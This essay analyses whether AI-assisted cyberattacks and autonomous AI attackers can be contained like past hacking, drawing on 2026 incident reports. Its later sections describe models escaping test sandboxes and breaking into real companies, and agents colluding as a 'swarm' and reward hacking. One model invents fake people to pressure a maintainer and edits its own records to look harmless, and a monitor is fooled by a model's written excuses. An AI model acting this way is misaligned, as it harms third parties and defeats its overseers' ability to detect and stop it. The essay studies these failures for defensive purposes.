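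Shortcuts past layered defences are common. NotPetya wiped nearly all of Maersk's 150 domain controllers because it could reach them all in the same way, and the intruders at Change Healthcare started with stolen credentials. AI agents look for shortcuts too. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

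Lohn expects AI to help organisations run more layers and investigate more of the alerts they produce. But if several layers rely on the same AI model, one trick may defeat them all, even if they come from different vendors.

Attacks may also be less independent than Lohn assumes, which would help defenders. A million copies of one model will often try the same things. If they try only 1,000 different approaches between them, defenders face something closer to 1,000 independent attacks than a million. Nobody seems to have measured how varied such attempts are. An operator could increase the variety by using several models or giving each agent different instructions.

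### Is AI better at finding intruders than at hiding them?

Undetected attackers eventually get through, so a lot depends on whether AI improves detection more than stealth. Maschmeyer (2026), who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* that it does. He describes hacking as a contest between deception and detection, in which attackers try to enter and manipulate a system unnoticed and defenders try to spot them. Language models are very good at recognising patterns in large amounts of data, but he thinks they struggle to produce anything original and cunning because their output resembles their training data.

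Maschmeyer expects the defenders' advantage to grow with the stakes. Large organisations have large networks, which give a detection system more data. The spies who attack them need custom tools and careful tradecraft, which are what AI is worst at, and a model's fabrications add a further risk of failure. He is pessimistic about small organisations. They can't afford advanced defences, so ordinary criminals with AI and well-known tools will do them more harm.

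One of Maschmeyer's test cases is a Chinese state-sponsored operation in 2025 that used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 targets. AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but few of the break-ins succeeded. The agents relied almost entirely on publicly available tools, which well-equipped defenders can recognise, and Claude sometimes made up passwords it claimed to have found. Maschmeyer infers that a spy who needed to get into one particular organisation would probably have failed.

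That inference is reasonable for a single attempt at a single target. An attacker who would settle for any of the 30 targets, or who can easily try again with a different approach, has less reason to care about a high failure rate. Failures hurt the attacker only when they alert the defenders, so the case is weaker evidence about stealth than it first appears. As Maschmeyer notes, Anthropic's account gave few technical details, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures were due to detection.

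Newer evidence weakens Maschmeyer's claim about originality. He considered the limits intrinsic to large language models and expected them to last unless developers moved to a different kind of model. Eight months later, AISI reported that the models in its Zero Energy test had formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks. AI can also deceive people. In Heiding and colleagues' 2024 experiment, AI-written phishing emails did as well as those by human experts. Fooling a monitoring system is a different skill, and the AISI test did not measure it. It is still unclear whether AI helps defenders see more than it helps attackers hide, which is the part of Maschmeyer's argument that matters most here.

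Maschmeyer's prediction also depends on both sides adopting AI and on defenders patching the flaws it finds. He writes that attackers may win if bureaucracy keeps patching slow, even though the technology suits defenders better.

### Acting on an alert

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, came close to the opposite conclusion in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). The post starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

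An attacking agent can easily tell when it has succeeded, because the exploit works or the malicious software makes contact from inside the target. AI tools do well with such clear feedback, which defenders often lack. A quiet week could mean that a new firewall rule is working, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder is well hidden.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker who fails can usually try again, but a defender's mistake can disrupt a live system. A patch might cut off staff who connect from home, or a firewall rule might block something the business needs. Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, since a company's board may see little difference between an attack that takes down its computers and a defensive mistake that does the same.

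Such mistakes could add up quickly. Suppose that a company's monitoring system checks a million events a day, ten of which are part of an attack, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. If software disconnected a machine after every alarm, the company could hardly function. Now suppose that an AI model reviews the alarms and correctly dismisses 99% of the false ones. About ten false alarms would remain, so about ten employees or servers would still be disconnected each day for no reason.

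Chismon and Maschmeyer could both be right, because one is writing mainly about responding to intruders and the other about noticing them. But noticing intruders helps only if the response follows soon enough. If an attacker needs an hour to break each layer and AI detects and removes intruders in ten minutes on average, λτ is 6 and only about 0.2% of attackers get past any one layer. If a person has to approve the removal and the average time rises to two hours, λτ falls to 0.5 and about 61% get past, so waiting for approval removes most of the benefit of fast detection.

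A sensible compromise is to automate actions that are easy to undo. Under the NCSC's framework, defenders judge an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one laptop from the network for 20 minutes does well on all five criteria, while rewriting a hospital's firewall rules at night does badly. Chismon suggests starting with even safer tasks, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts.

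The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes the NCSC's plan for AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon says that making such agents safe enough to act by themselves is still an unsolved problem, and that it is too risky for organisations to wait for a solution.

### A contest between AI agents

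In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested AI attackers against AI defenders in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. In each match, two teams received identical, vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had one agent to attack the other team's machine and one to defend its own, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrator access, while the attacking agent had only the other machine's internet address. A match lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points when their services stopped working.

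Each team in each match produced one result, for 46 in total. The defenders did better, but their lead disappeared when success also required keeping every service running.

| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one vulnerability | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept all services available | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no attacker got in | 15.2% |

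Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability, including those that control remote logins. In ten of the eleven matches that had a winner, the two teams scored equally on attack, and the team that kept its services running better won. Chismon worries about mistakes like these, although some machines lost points even when no agent had patched anything.

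Balassone and colleagues conclude that attackers and defenders were about evenly matched under realistic conditions, but 46 results are too few to establish that. The true difference between the success rates for breaking in and for patching without disruption could be anywhere from 22 percentage points in the attackers' favour to 14 points in the defenders'. The two rates are also hard to compare, because a team could patch one vulnerability and still lose its machine through another.

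The result has several limitations. Fifteen minutes was too short for many multi-step attacks, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents when they got stuck. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such tools. Claude Sonnet 4 is also much less capable than the models that solved Zero Energy. Each team had only one machine to protect, which an attacker could reach directly, so the contest did not test whether several layers of defence would have held.

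## Have AI-assisted attacks caused more damage so far?

Real attacks can show whether society will absorb AI-assisted attacks, which contests on practice machines can't. If hacking with AI is like earlier hacking, attacks should increase, defenders should spend more, and losses should stay a modest share of the business people do online. Critics of the analogy expect losses to rise and stay high, or one attack to cause a disaster.

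### Figures that could tell the forecasts apart

Both sides expect more attacks, so a growing number of attempts fits either forecast. Five other figures are more useful.

| Figure | If the analogy holds | If its critics are right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful breaches | Grow about as fast as online activity | Grow much faster | New disclosure laws also raise the count |
| Ransom payments | Level or rising slowly | Rise sharply and stay high | Many victims pay in secret |
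| Insured losses | Grow with the number of policies | Cost per policy climbs, and insurers withdraw cover | Policies exclude some losses and cap the rest |
| Time to recover | Days or weeks, as before | Months, or long outages at many organisations at once | Few victims publish it |
| Losses as a share of online activity | Roughly level | Keep rising for years | Depends on what counts as a loss |

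The measure closest to Tabarrok's claim is losses as a share of online activity. But that share could stay level if frightened companies took services offline, even though their customers would lose those services. Anyone using this measure should also check which services organisations have withdrawn.

One bad year would not refute the analogy, because society absorbed a wave of big worms that lasted from 1999 to 2004. If losses were still climbing after five years, that would be much harder to reconcile with the reassuring view.

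### Losses before the newest models

Full-year totals for 2026 will not appear until 2027. The totals for 2025 provide a baseline, because AI could already help with intrusions that year but seldom completed one.

Ransom payments support the analogy. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $1.25 billion in 2023, $890 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. Ransomware gangs claimed about 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, so the average payment per claimed victim fell by almost 40%. But the insurer Chubb's average claim from large American companies doubled that year.

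By contrast, the losses that victims reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. These losses equalled about 0.5%, 1.4% and 1.7% of American online retail sales. Retail sales are a crude measure of online activity, though, and much of the money went to fake investments and other scams in which the victims made the payments themselves.

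Most of the increase also came before AI could do much hacking. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about $890 million of the 2025 losses, or 4%, although victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI. So AI probably doesn't explain the trend. But the trend shows that losses can grow faster than online business for years, which Tabarrok's account doesn't predict.

### How good AI has become at whole intrusions

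AISI's test *The Last Ones* simulates a 32-step takeover of a small company's network, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

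A later version finished six times out of ten, according to tokenfeed's *an ai just passed every cyberattack test britain could design*, a post on a minor website. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. With so few attempts, luck could account for some of the improvement.

Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed the attack 30% of the time would fail at any given step 3.7% of the time. Cutting that failure rate to 1.6% would double the completion rate to 60%.

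AISI also tracks how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, as tokenfeed reports. The time would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

In the newest result, OpenAI's two Astra models broke into Zero Energy, the better-defended network, in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that AISI spent five months building the network and expected it to stay difficult for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Its median cost was about two fifths of GPT-6 Astra's $429.

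Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. That gives an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search through. AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than *The Last Ones*, so the result cannot be used to calculate a new doubling time. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence of a slowdown.

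In an earlier Transformer article, *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, Schneier said that when people told an AI to break into a network, "the results aren't great". These results show that this is no longer true, at least for simulated networks. In the same article, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI pointed out that NotPetya, perhaps the costliest attack in history, did $10 billion of damage and that other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. His point still holds, but it is based on attacks by people who did not have these AI tools.

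### Three early campaigns

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese espionage operation that relied on Claude for most of its work. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People intervened at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign.

Anthropic did not estimate the financial damage. Stolen secrets rarely have a price, so even a very successful spying campaign might not show up in loss figures. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its monitoring works, but it was also admitting that attackers had misused its product, which makes the basic account easier to believe.

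*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two cases from that year. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack and got into several devices by reusing stolen passwords. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, so ordinary precautions would probably have stopped the attack.

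In June investigators found that someone had built a testing laboratory for malicious software. AI agents there collected new techniques from security research, tried them against security products and reported the results. GAO's summary names no victims of the laboratory, but the case still bears on the dispute over whether AI helps attackers hide, because it shows that at least one attacker was working systematically on ways to avoid detection.

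The three cases differ considerably, and none shows how often AI-assisted attacks succeed in general. In the espionage case, skilled attackers delegated most of the work to AI and mostly failed, while in the February case an unskilled attacker succeeded against neglected devices. GAO took its two cases from industry reports, so its account does not independently confirm them.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

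Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but on 22 September the journalist Alexander Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Within two months, government agencies were describing a much busier period.

On 13 November the FBI warned about Artex, a free tool released that summer that lets almost any AI model carry out several stages of an attack. Some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing the target to gaining privileged access, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). Researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. The developer, a Chinese security engineer, denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and removed it, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

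Attackers used Artex against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. In South Korea they took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions, according to the FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). An attack on the backup service of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, led to attempted logins at more than 2,250 customer accounts, though the FBI did not say how many attempts succeeded. Microsoft attributed the attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state.

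CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), published on 1 December, reports "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. Several large US departments reported cyber incidents in the same period, but not all of those incidents have a known link to AI.

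*AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described Artex as an example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks.

The European Commission suffered one of the more disruptive attacks. It detected the first signs on 22 October. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission said it knew of no ransom demand. It later found that the attackers had exposed names and email addresses of people who used its training site, EU Academy (Kovacs, 2026, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*).

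Two more governments disclosed attacks on 30 November. The British prime minister said that an attack using AI tools had forced some of the welfare and pensions department's services offline the week before. Canada's foreign ministry had discovered a breach of its online export permit system on 25 November, shut the system down and restored it three days later. ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) notes that Canada had not said whether the attackers took any information, and had not linked the attack to the other two.

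The known damage from AI-assisted attacks is small compared with that from earlier attacks. Intruders at Change Healthcare, for example, took data about 190 million people, and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion. However, investigations of the AI-assisted attacks have only just begun, and the cost of an attack can take months to emerge. UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, needed most of a year to restore its main claims service.

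CISA writes that the new tools have not changed attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. That supports step 3 of the reassuring argument, that AI-assisted attacks pose the same kind of problem as earlier ones. But CISA also finds that attackers now reach more organisations and try a wider variety of routes. This weakens the hope that AI agents will all attempt the same few things and fail together.

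### Steeper figures from security companies

Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, has reported a fourfold rise in daily attacks. This contradicts the calm picture of September only if daily attacks are a good measure of harm. A vendor counts more attacks when it gains customers or improves its sensors, and a tool that makes 1,000 failed attempts can add 1,000 attacks to the count without creating any new victims.

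Other vendors' studies from August 2026 are more informative about how attacks have changed. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises findings that intruders sometimes moved beyond the first machine in under 30 minutes, which leaves defenders little time. Phishing, stolen credentials and badly configured systems remained the main risks. In two months, Palo Alto's AI system confirmed about 14,000 flaws in nearly 4,000 open-source projects, and more than 99% of them had never been reported. Attackers could exploit these flaws, but the study does not show that they have.

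Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that autonomous hacking "has arrived" and urges the United States to speed up its work on AI for attack and defence. Booz Allen is a defence contractor and would benefit from that spending. The report's examples include a reported operation in August by suspected Chinese hackers against several government organisations in an Asian country. Such cases are good evidence of what AI can do, but not of how much damage AI-assisted attacks have caused.

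The government warnings are stronger evidence than AI companies' security analyses, which Bengio and colleagues relied on in February 2026 for their finding that attackers were using AI in real operations. By November, the FBI and CISA, which have no products to sell, were reporting incidents they had investigated or helped to contain. Both agencies want organisations to take the threat seriously, and they mainly see cases that victims report, so their warnings show that attacks are common but not how much damage they cause.

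### Why harm might lag behind capability

Criminals may have been slow to change their habits. Hughes and colleagues found little disruption from AI in their data from underground forums. If habit is the main obstacle to criminals using AI, ordinary crime should rise steadily in 2027 as the tools spread, mostly harming small firms and individuals. But attackers were using Artex within weeks of its release, which suggests that the delay can be short. Greig reports that Amazon also found an operation that stole credentials for AI services and used them to run its search for more credentials.

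Safeguards are a more convincing explanation. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off. OpenAI keeps those safeguards on for the public and gives a less restricted version only to approved security specialists. The FBI found that Artex users mostly chose cheap Chinese models with no noticeable safeguards. Real attackers have therefore mostly used weaker models than those that solved Zero Energy.

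That protection will end when an open-weight model matches GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tests. If that gap holds, a comparable model should appear between March and June 2027. If this explanation is right, break-ins at well-defended organisations should rise quickly in the second half of 2027.

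Defence may also be limiting the damage. Record numbers of patches have fixed many vulnerabilities, and the Commission and Canada both shut systems down before the attackers could do more. Greig reports that Artex makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms, although defenders struggle to keep up with its speed. If defence explains the gap, attempts should keep rising in 2027 while a smaller share succeed, and victims should still recover within days or weeks. Large technology companies would fare about as well as they do now, but hospitals and local governments would fare worse.

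A related sign to watch is how many organisations follow the FBI's new advice to let software revoke stolen credentials and isolate machines automatically, with staff reviewing these actions afterwards. Both steps are fairly easy to undo if the software makes a mistake.

Some of the harm may be hidden. The Commission announced the attack on it four weeks after detecting it, and spies try to keep their victims from ever finding out. If under-reporting is the explanation, many of the breaches disclosed in 2027 will turn out to have begun in 2026, and estimates of the 2026 losses will keep rising. Under-reporting could hide a great deal of data theft, but not a long failure of electricity or payments.

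Finally, very little time has passed. Suppose that attacks costing at least $10 billion used to happen once a decade on average, and that AI has made them ten times as frequent. If they occur independently, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the average number per year.

| Period without such an attack | Chance at the old rate | Chance at ten times the old rate |
|---|---|---|
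| August to early December 2026 | 97% | 72% |
| August 2026 to the end of 2027 | 87% | 24% |

An autumn without another NotPetya is therefore almost as likely if the danger has grown tenfold as if it has not changed. A quiet 2027 would be much better evidence for the reassuring view, particularly if attackers had open-weight models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra for half the year. Insurers may learn sooner whether ordinary attacks are causing more damage, because they receive thousands of claims a year.

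## Does the comparison hold when the attacker is the AI system itself?

In the attacks of autumn 2026, people chose the targets and AI did much of the work. Earlier that year, AI systems had broken into real organisations without anyone asking them to. Those earlier break-ins test the strongest form of the comparison, in which a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) is just another hacker for society to contain.

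### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Most of the known cases began as security tests. Developers measure how well a model can hack by giving it a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They usually switch off the filters that stop the model from helping with attacks.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three exercises in which Claude models broke into real companies. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic found a fourth case in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious.

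In its own tests, UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 test runs in July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The largest case started inside OpenAI, where many copies of an unreleased research model were working separately on a very hard hacking test, with no internet access and no approved way to communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the copies turned a shared software store into a message board and used flaws in the store to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test's solutions. Most copies already had the flags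 (the strings that prove a hack succeeded), but they had read that the grader would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

| AI system | What it did | Known harm | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Unauthorised access | August, about seven months later |
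| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records | 24 July, up to about three months later |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | 15 systems ran it, and the model entered a security firm's database | 24 July, as above |
| Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | 24 July, as above |
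| OpenAI agents, July | Attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | Ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took some private data | 19 July, 11 days after they regained internet access |
| Mostly Claude Mythos 5, AISI test | Tried to get malicious code into a public software project | None found | 28 July, within about three days |

Other companies and a government have reported similar cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta's models hacked real systems during testing. The Indian Express reported Google's case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor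 but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

### Were these accidents or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic called its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think they were in a simulation. But after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that they were on the real internet, and had acted recklessly.

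Mythos 5 behaved the worst. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computer's clock showed the year as 2026. Anthropic re-ran the model from points partway through the attack, with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

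The research model had looked better in July because it stopped once it recognised that its target was real. But it kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so its stopping in July may have been luck.

OpenAI blamed reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the developers did not intend) and persistence at tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. At AISI, a mistake in some of the instructions also contributed by making the exercise look unsolvable within the rules. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed.

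All the well-documented cases involved AI attackers in the sense used here, since their operators did not want the break-ins, but the systems were trying to finish their assigned tasks. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempts to hide. At AISI, however, an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour in that test severe.

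These cases are weaker evidence about an AI system with long-term aims of its own. Such a system would have reason to avoid easily detected attacks during a test, when its developers record everything it does. Investigators are therefore more likely to find reckless systems than careful ones, which makes the known cases a biased sample.

### Weak passwords and missing guards

Claude's break-ins mostly used weak passwords, pages open to anyone and exposed credentials. The OpenAI agents also started their attack on Hugging Face with credentials they found in public. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar argues that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. He sees the OpenAI case as more about containment than about a new kind of attacker.

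Ordinary precautions often worked where people had taken them. The software library's security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. At AISI, a human maintainer refused the malicious code even though the agent had invented several people to press for approval. A member of the public who received suspicious code opened it on an isolated machine. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour.

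But in the same cases, the precautions were often missing. The two companies that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the intrusions. The developers had also neglected the basic steps of checking that the test machines were offline and watching the tests as they ran. OpenAI had monitors that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it had not connected them to these tests.

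Good passwords would not have stopped everything, because the OpenAI agents also found and combined several zero-days, both in OpenAI's software store and at Hugging Face. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that developers must build test environments that prevent harm even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

### What held human hackers back

Six conditions have limited human hackers, and AI systems escape some of them more than others.

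| What limits human hackers | Does it limit an AI attacker? |
|---|---|
| Need for profit | No, though it still needs computing and sometimes money |
| Fear of arrest | No, though governments can punish its developer |
| Need for accomplices | Perhaps not, if copies of the model cooperate |
| Human speed | Only where it has to wait for people or slow equipment |
| Outsider status | Often not, because it may already work inside the organisation |
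| Defenders of similar ability | Yes, if defenders can get a comparable model |

OpenAI paid for the computing, so its agents were able to spend days on an attack that could earn them nothing. Herley's account of attackers who need a profit therefore does not apply to them.

A lack of money can still hinder an AI attacker, though it only delayed Mythos 5. The model needed an email address to publish its package, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to buy a number, but failed. It then found a free email provider that did not require a phone number.

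An AI system that left its developer's computers would face larger bills. If its weights, the files that make up the trained model, took up one terabyte, copying them over a one-gigabit connection would take a little over two hours. Running them might take eight high-end chips, which at $3 an hour each would cost about $17,000 a month. The system would have to steal the money or the computing, or find a person willing to provide it. Banks and cloud companies already look for such theft, so some of the old restraints would apply again. In the first three cases, Anthropic found that Claude had not tried to copy itself elsewhere.

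A model cannot be arrested, and threatening to switch it off can deter it only if it takes its own future into account. Governments can instead threaten its developer with legal penalties. Unlike most ransomware gangs, a large AI company has offices, customers and executives within reach of the courts. The threat gives the company a reason to contain its models, but it does not help once a model is running on computers whose owner nobody can identify.

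Odlyzko thought accomplices limit criminals because accomplices make mistakes and talk. The OpenAI and AISI agents cooperated without anyone setting it up. The OpenAI agents recruited one another, divided the work so that some looked for flaws and others for credentials, and called themselves a "swarm". At AISI, one agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created.

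The OpenAI agents also cooperated clumsily. Some got in each other's way or ignored requests to pause. Others called the attack unethical and refused to join, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Having accomplices was therefore still a weakness, although OpenAI's investigation started with a security alert, not a complaint from an agent that had refused.

The agents found the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and had wide access to several groups of its servers by 12 July, which might have taken a skilled human team weeks. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. That is soon enough to interrupt a two-day attack if the alert comes near the start.

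Hugging Face did use AI to defend itself, running a Chinese model on its own computers to respond to the breach, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). It also disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert, so it noticed the attack before OpenAI did. But the main attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model, which Hugging Face could not have bought. An AI attacker that starts inside a leading laboratory will often be ahead of any model its victims can use, probably by several months.

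### An insider that runs the defences

The most serious objection to the comparison is that an AI system may already have access to what it attacks. Nearly all the attackers in the historical record had to get in from outside, but an AI agent that works for a company may start with an account, passwords and permission to change code. It may also write the firewall rules and read the alerts.

Organisations have already had to deal with untrustworthy insiders. Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, copied a huge number of secret documents from the US National Security Agency before he left in 2013. The usual precautions are to give each person only the access their job requires, and to have a second person approve anything dangerous. These can work for AI agents too, but only if the reviewer's judgement is independent of the agent's.

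Anthropic tested this kind of review on its own cases. It gave the record of the Mythos 5 attack to a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8, which flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had written throughout that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half the actions. Both models came from Anthropic, but the test does not show that this caused the mistake, since another company's model might have accepted the same explanation.

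The remedy seems simple in this case, because a monitor can judge actions without reading the excuses. Defence would be harder if the attacker could change the monitor, and the OpenAI agents were getting close to being able to. They forged administrator credentials for the shared software store, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster.

### When copies fail together

A company with a thousand employees will have a few dishonest ones, but they will seldom all act against it on the same day. A thousand copies of one model might, if the same situation misleads them all. If a company's defences all rely on that model, they could then all fail at once, which is called a common-mode failure.

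The incidents suggest that copies of a model behave alike in some situations and differently in others. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real company, and did not stop for that reason in any of them. In AISI's test, by contrast, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

Copies that begin differently can still influence one another. One OpenAI agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as permission. OpenAI says it is now training models to distrust such instructions. If that training works, one bad copy will find it harder to recruit the rest, but they could still all make the same mistake independently.

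### Yampolskiy's argument about a single failure

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made a more general objection in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), written with M. S. Spellchecker. Security specialists try to reduce the number of successful attacks, because an organisation can recover from most of them. A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, might do permanent damage the first time its controls failed, so its developers would need to prevent every failure.

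An ordinary security team would be very pleased with controls that fail once in 1,000 critical occasions. But if every failure is permanent, the controls have to avoid even one, and the chance of at least one over 1,000 independent occasions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The argument depends on one failure being enough. This is true only if the system can turn a break-in into lasting control or irreversible harm before anyone stops it. The controls on the systems of 2026 failed repeatedly, but none of those systems did this, and the victims recovered. This is good evidence that failures are survivable at the present level of ability, but weak evidence about much more capable systems. Nobody knows at what level of ability a single failure would become permanent, or whether there would be any warning before a system reached it.

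### Replaying the crime and switching off the criminal

One reply is that developers can test an AI system before release, copy it, read much of its reasoning and switch it off, none of which the police can do to a hacker.

The AISI case shows how useful it is that investigators can rerun an AI's decision with details changed, which they can't do with a human attacker. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the model from the moment before it submitted the malicious code. They edited its summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then let it continue in a simulation. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked every time. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. After they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK",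 it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that an attack would cause real harm. A developer who only questioned the models would have thought them much safer than they were.

This reply assumes that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But models are getting better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5, and they left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often. In a separate evaluation, GPT-6 Astra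 carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, so newer models are not reliably safer.

Switching a system off works only if someone notices the problem in time and controls every copy. AISI met both conditions, and OpenAI eventually did too when it quarantined the research model's weights. Anthropic's tests had ended long before anyone learned what had happened in them. With an open-weight model, no one controls all the copies, so a developer that discovers a dangerous tendency after release can only warn people.

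### Would rival systems oppose one another?

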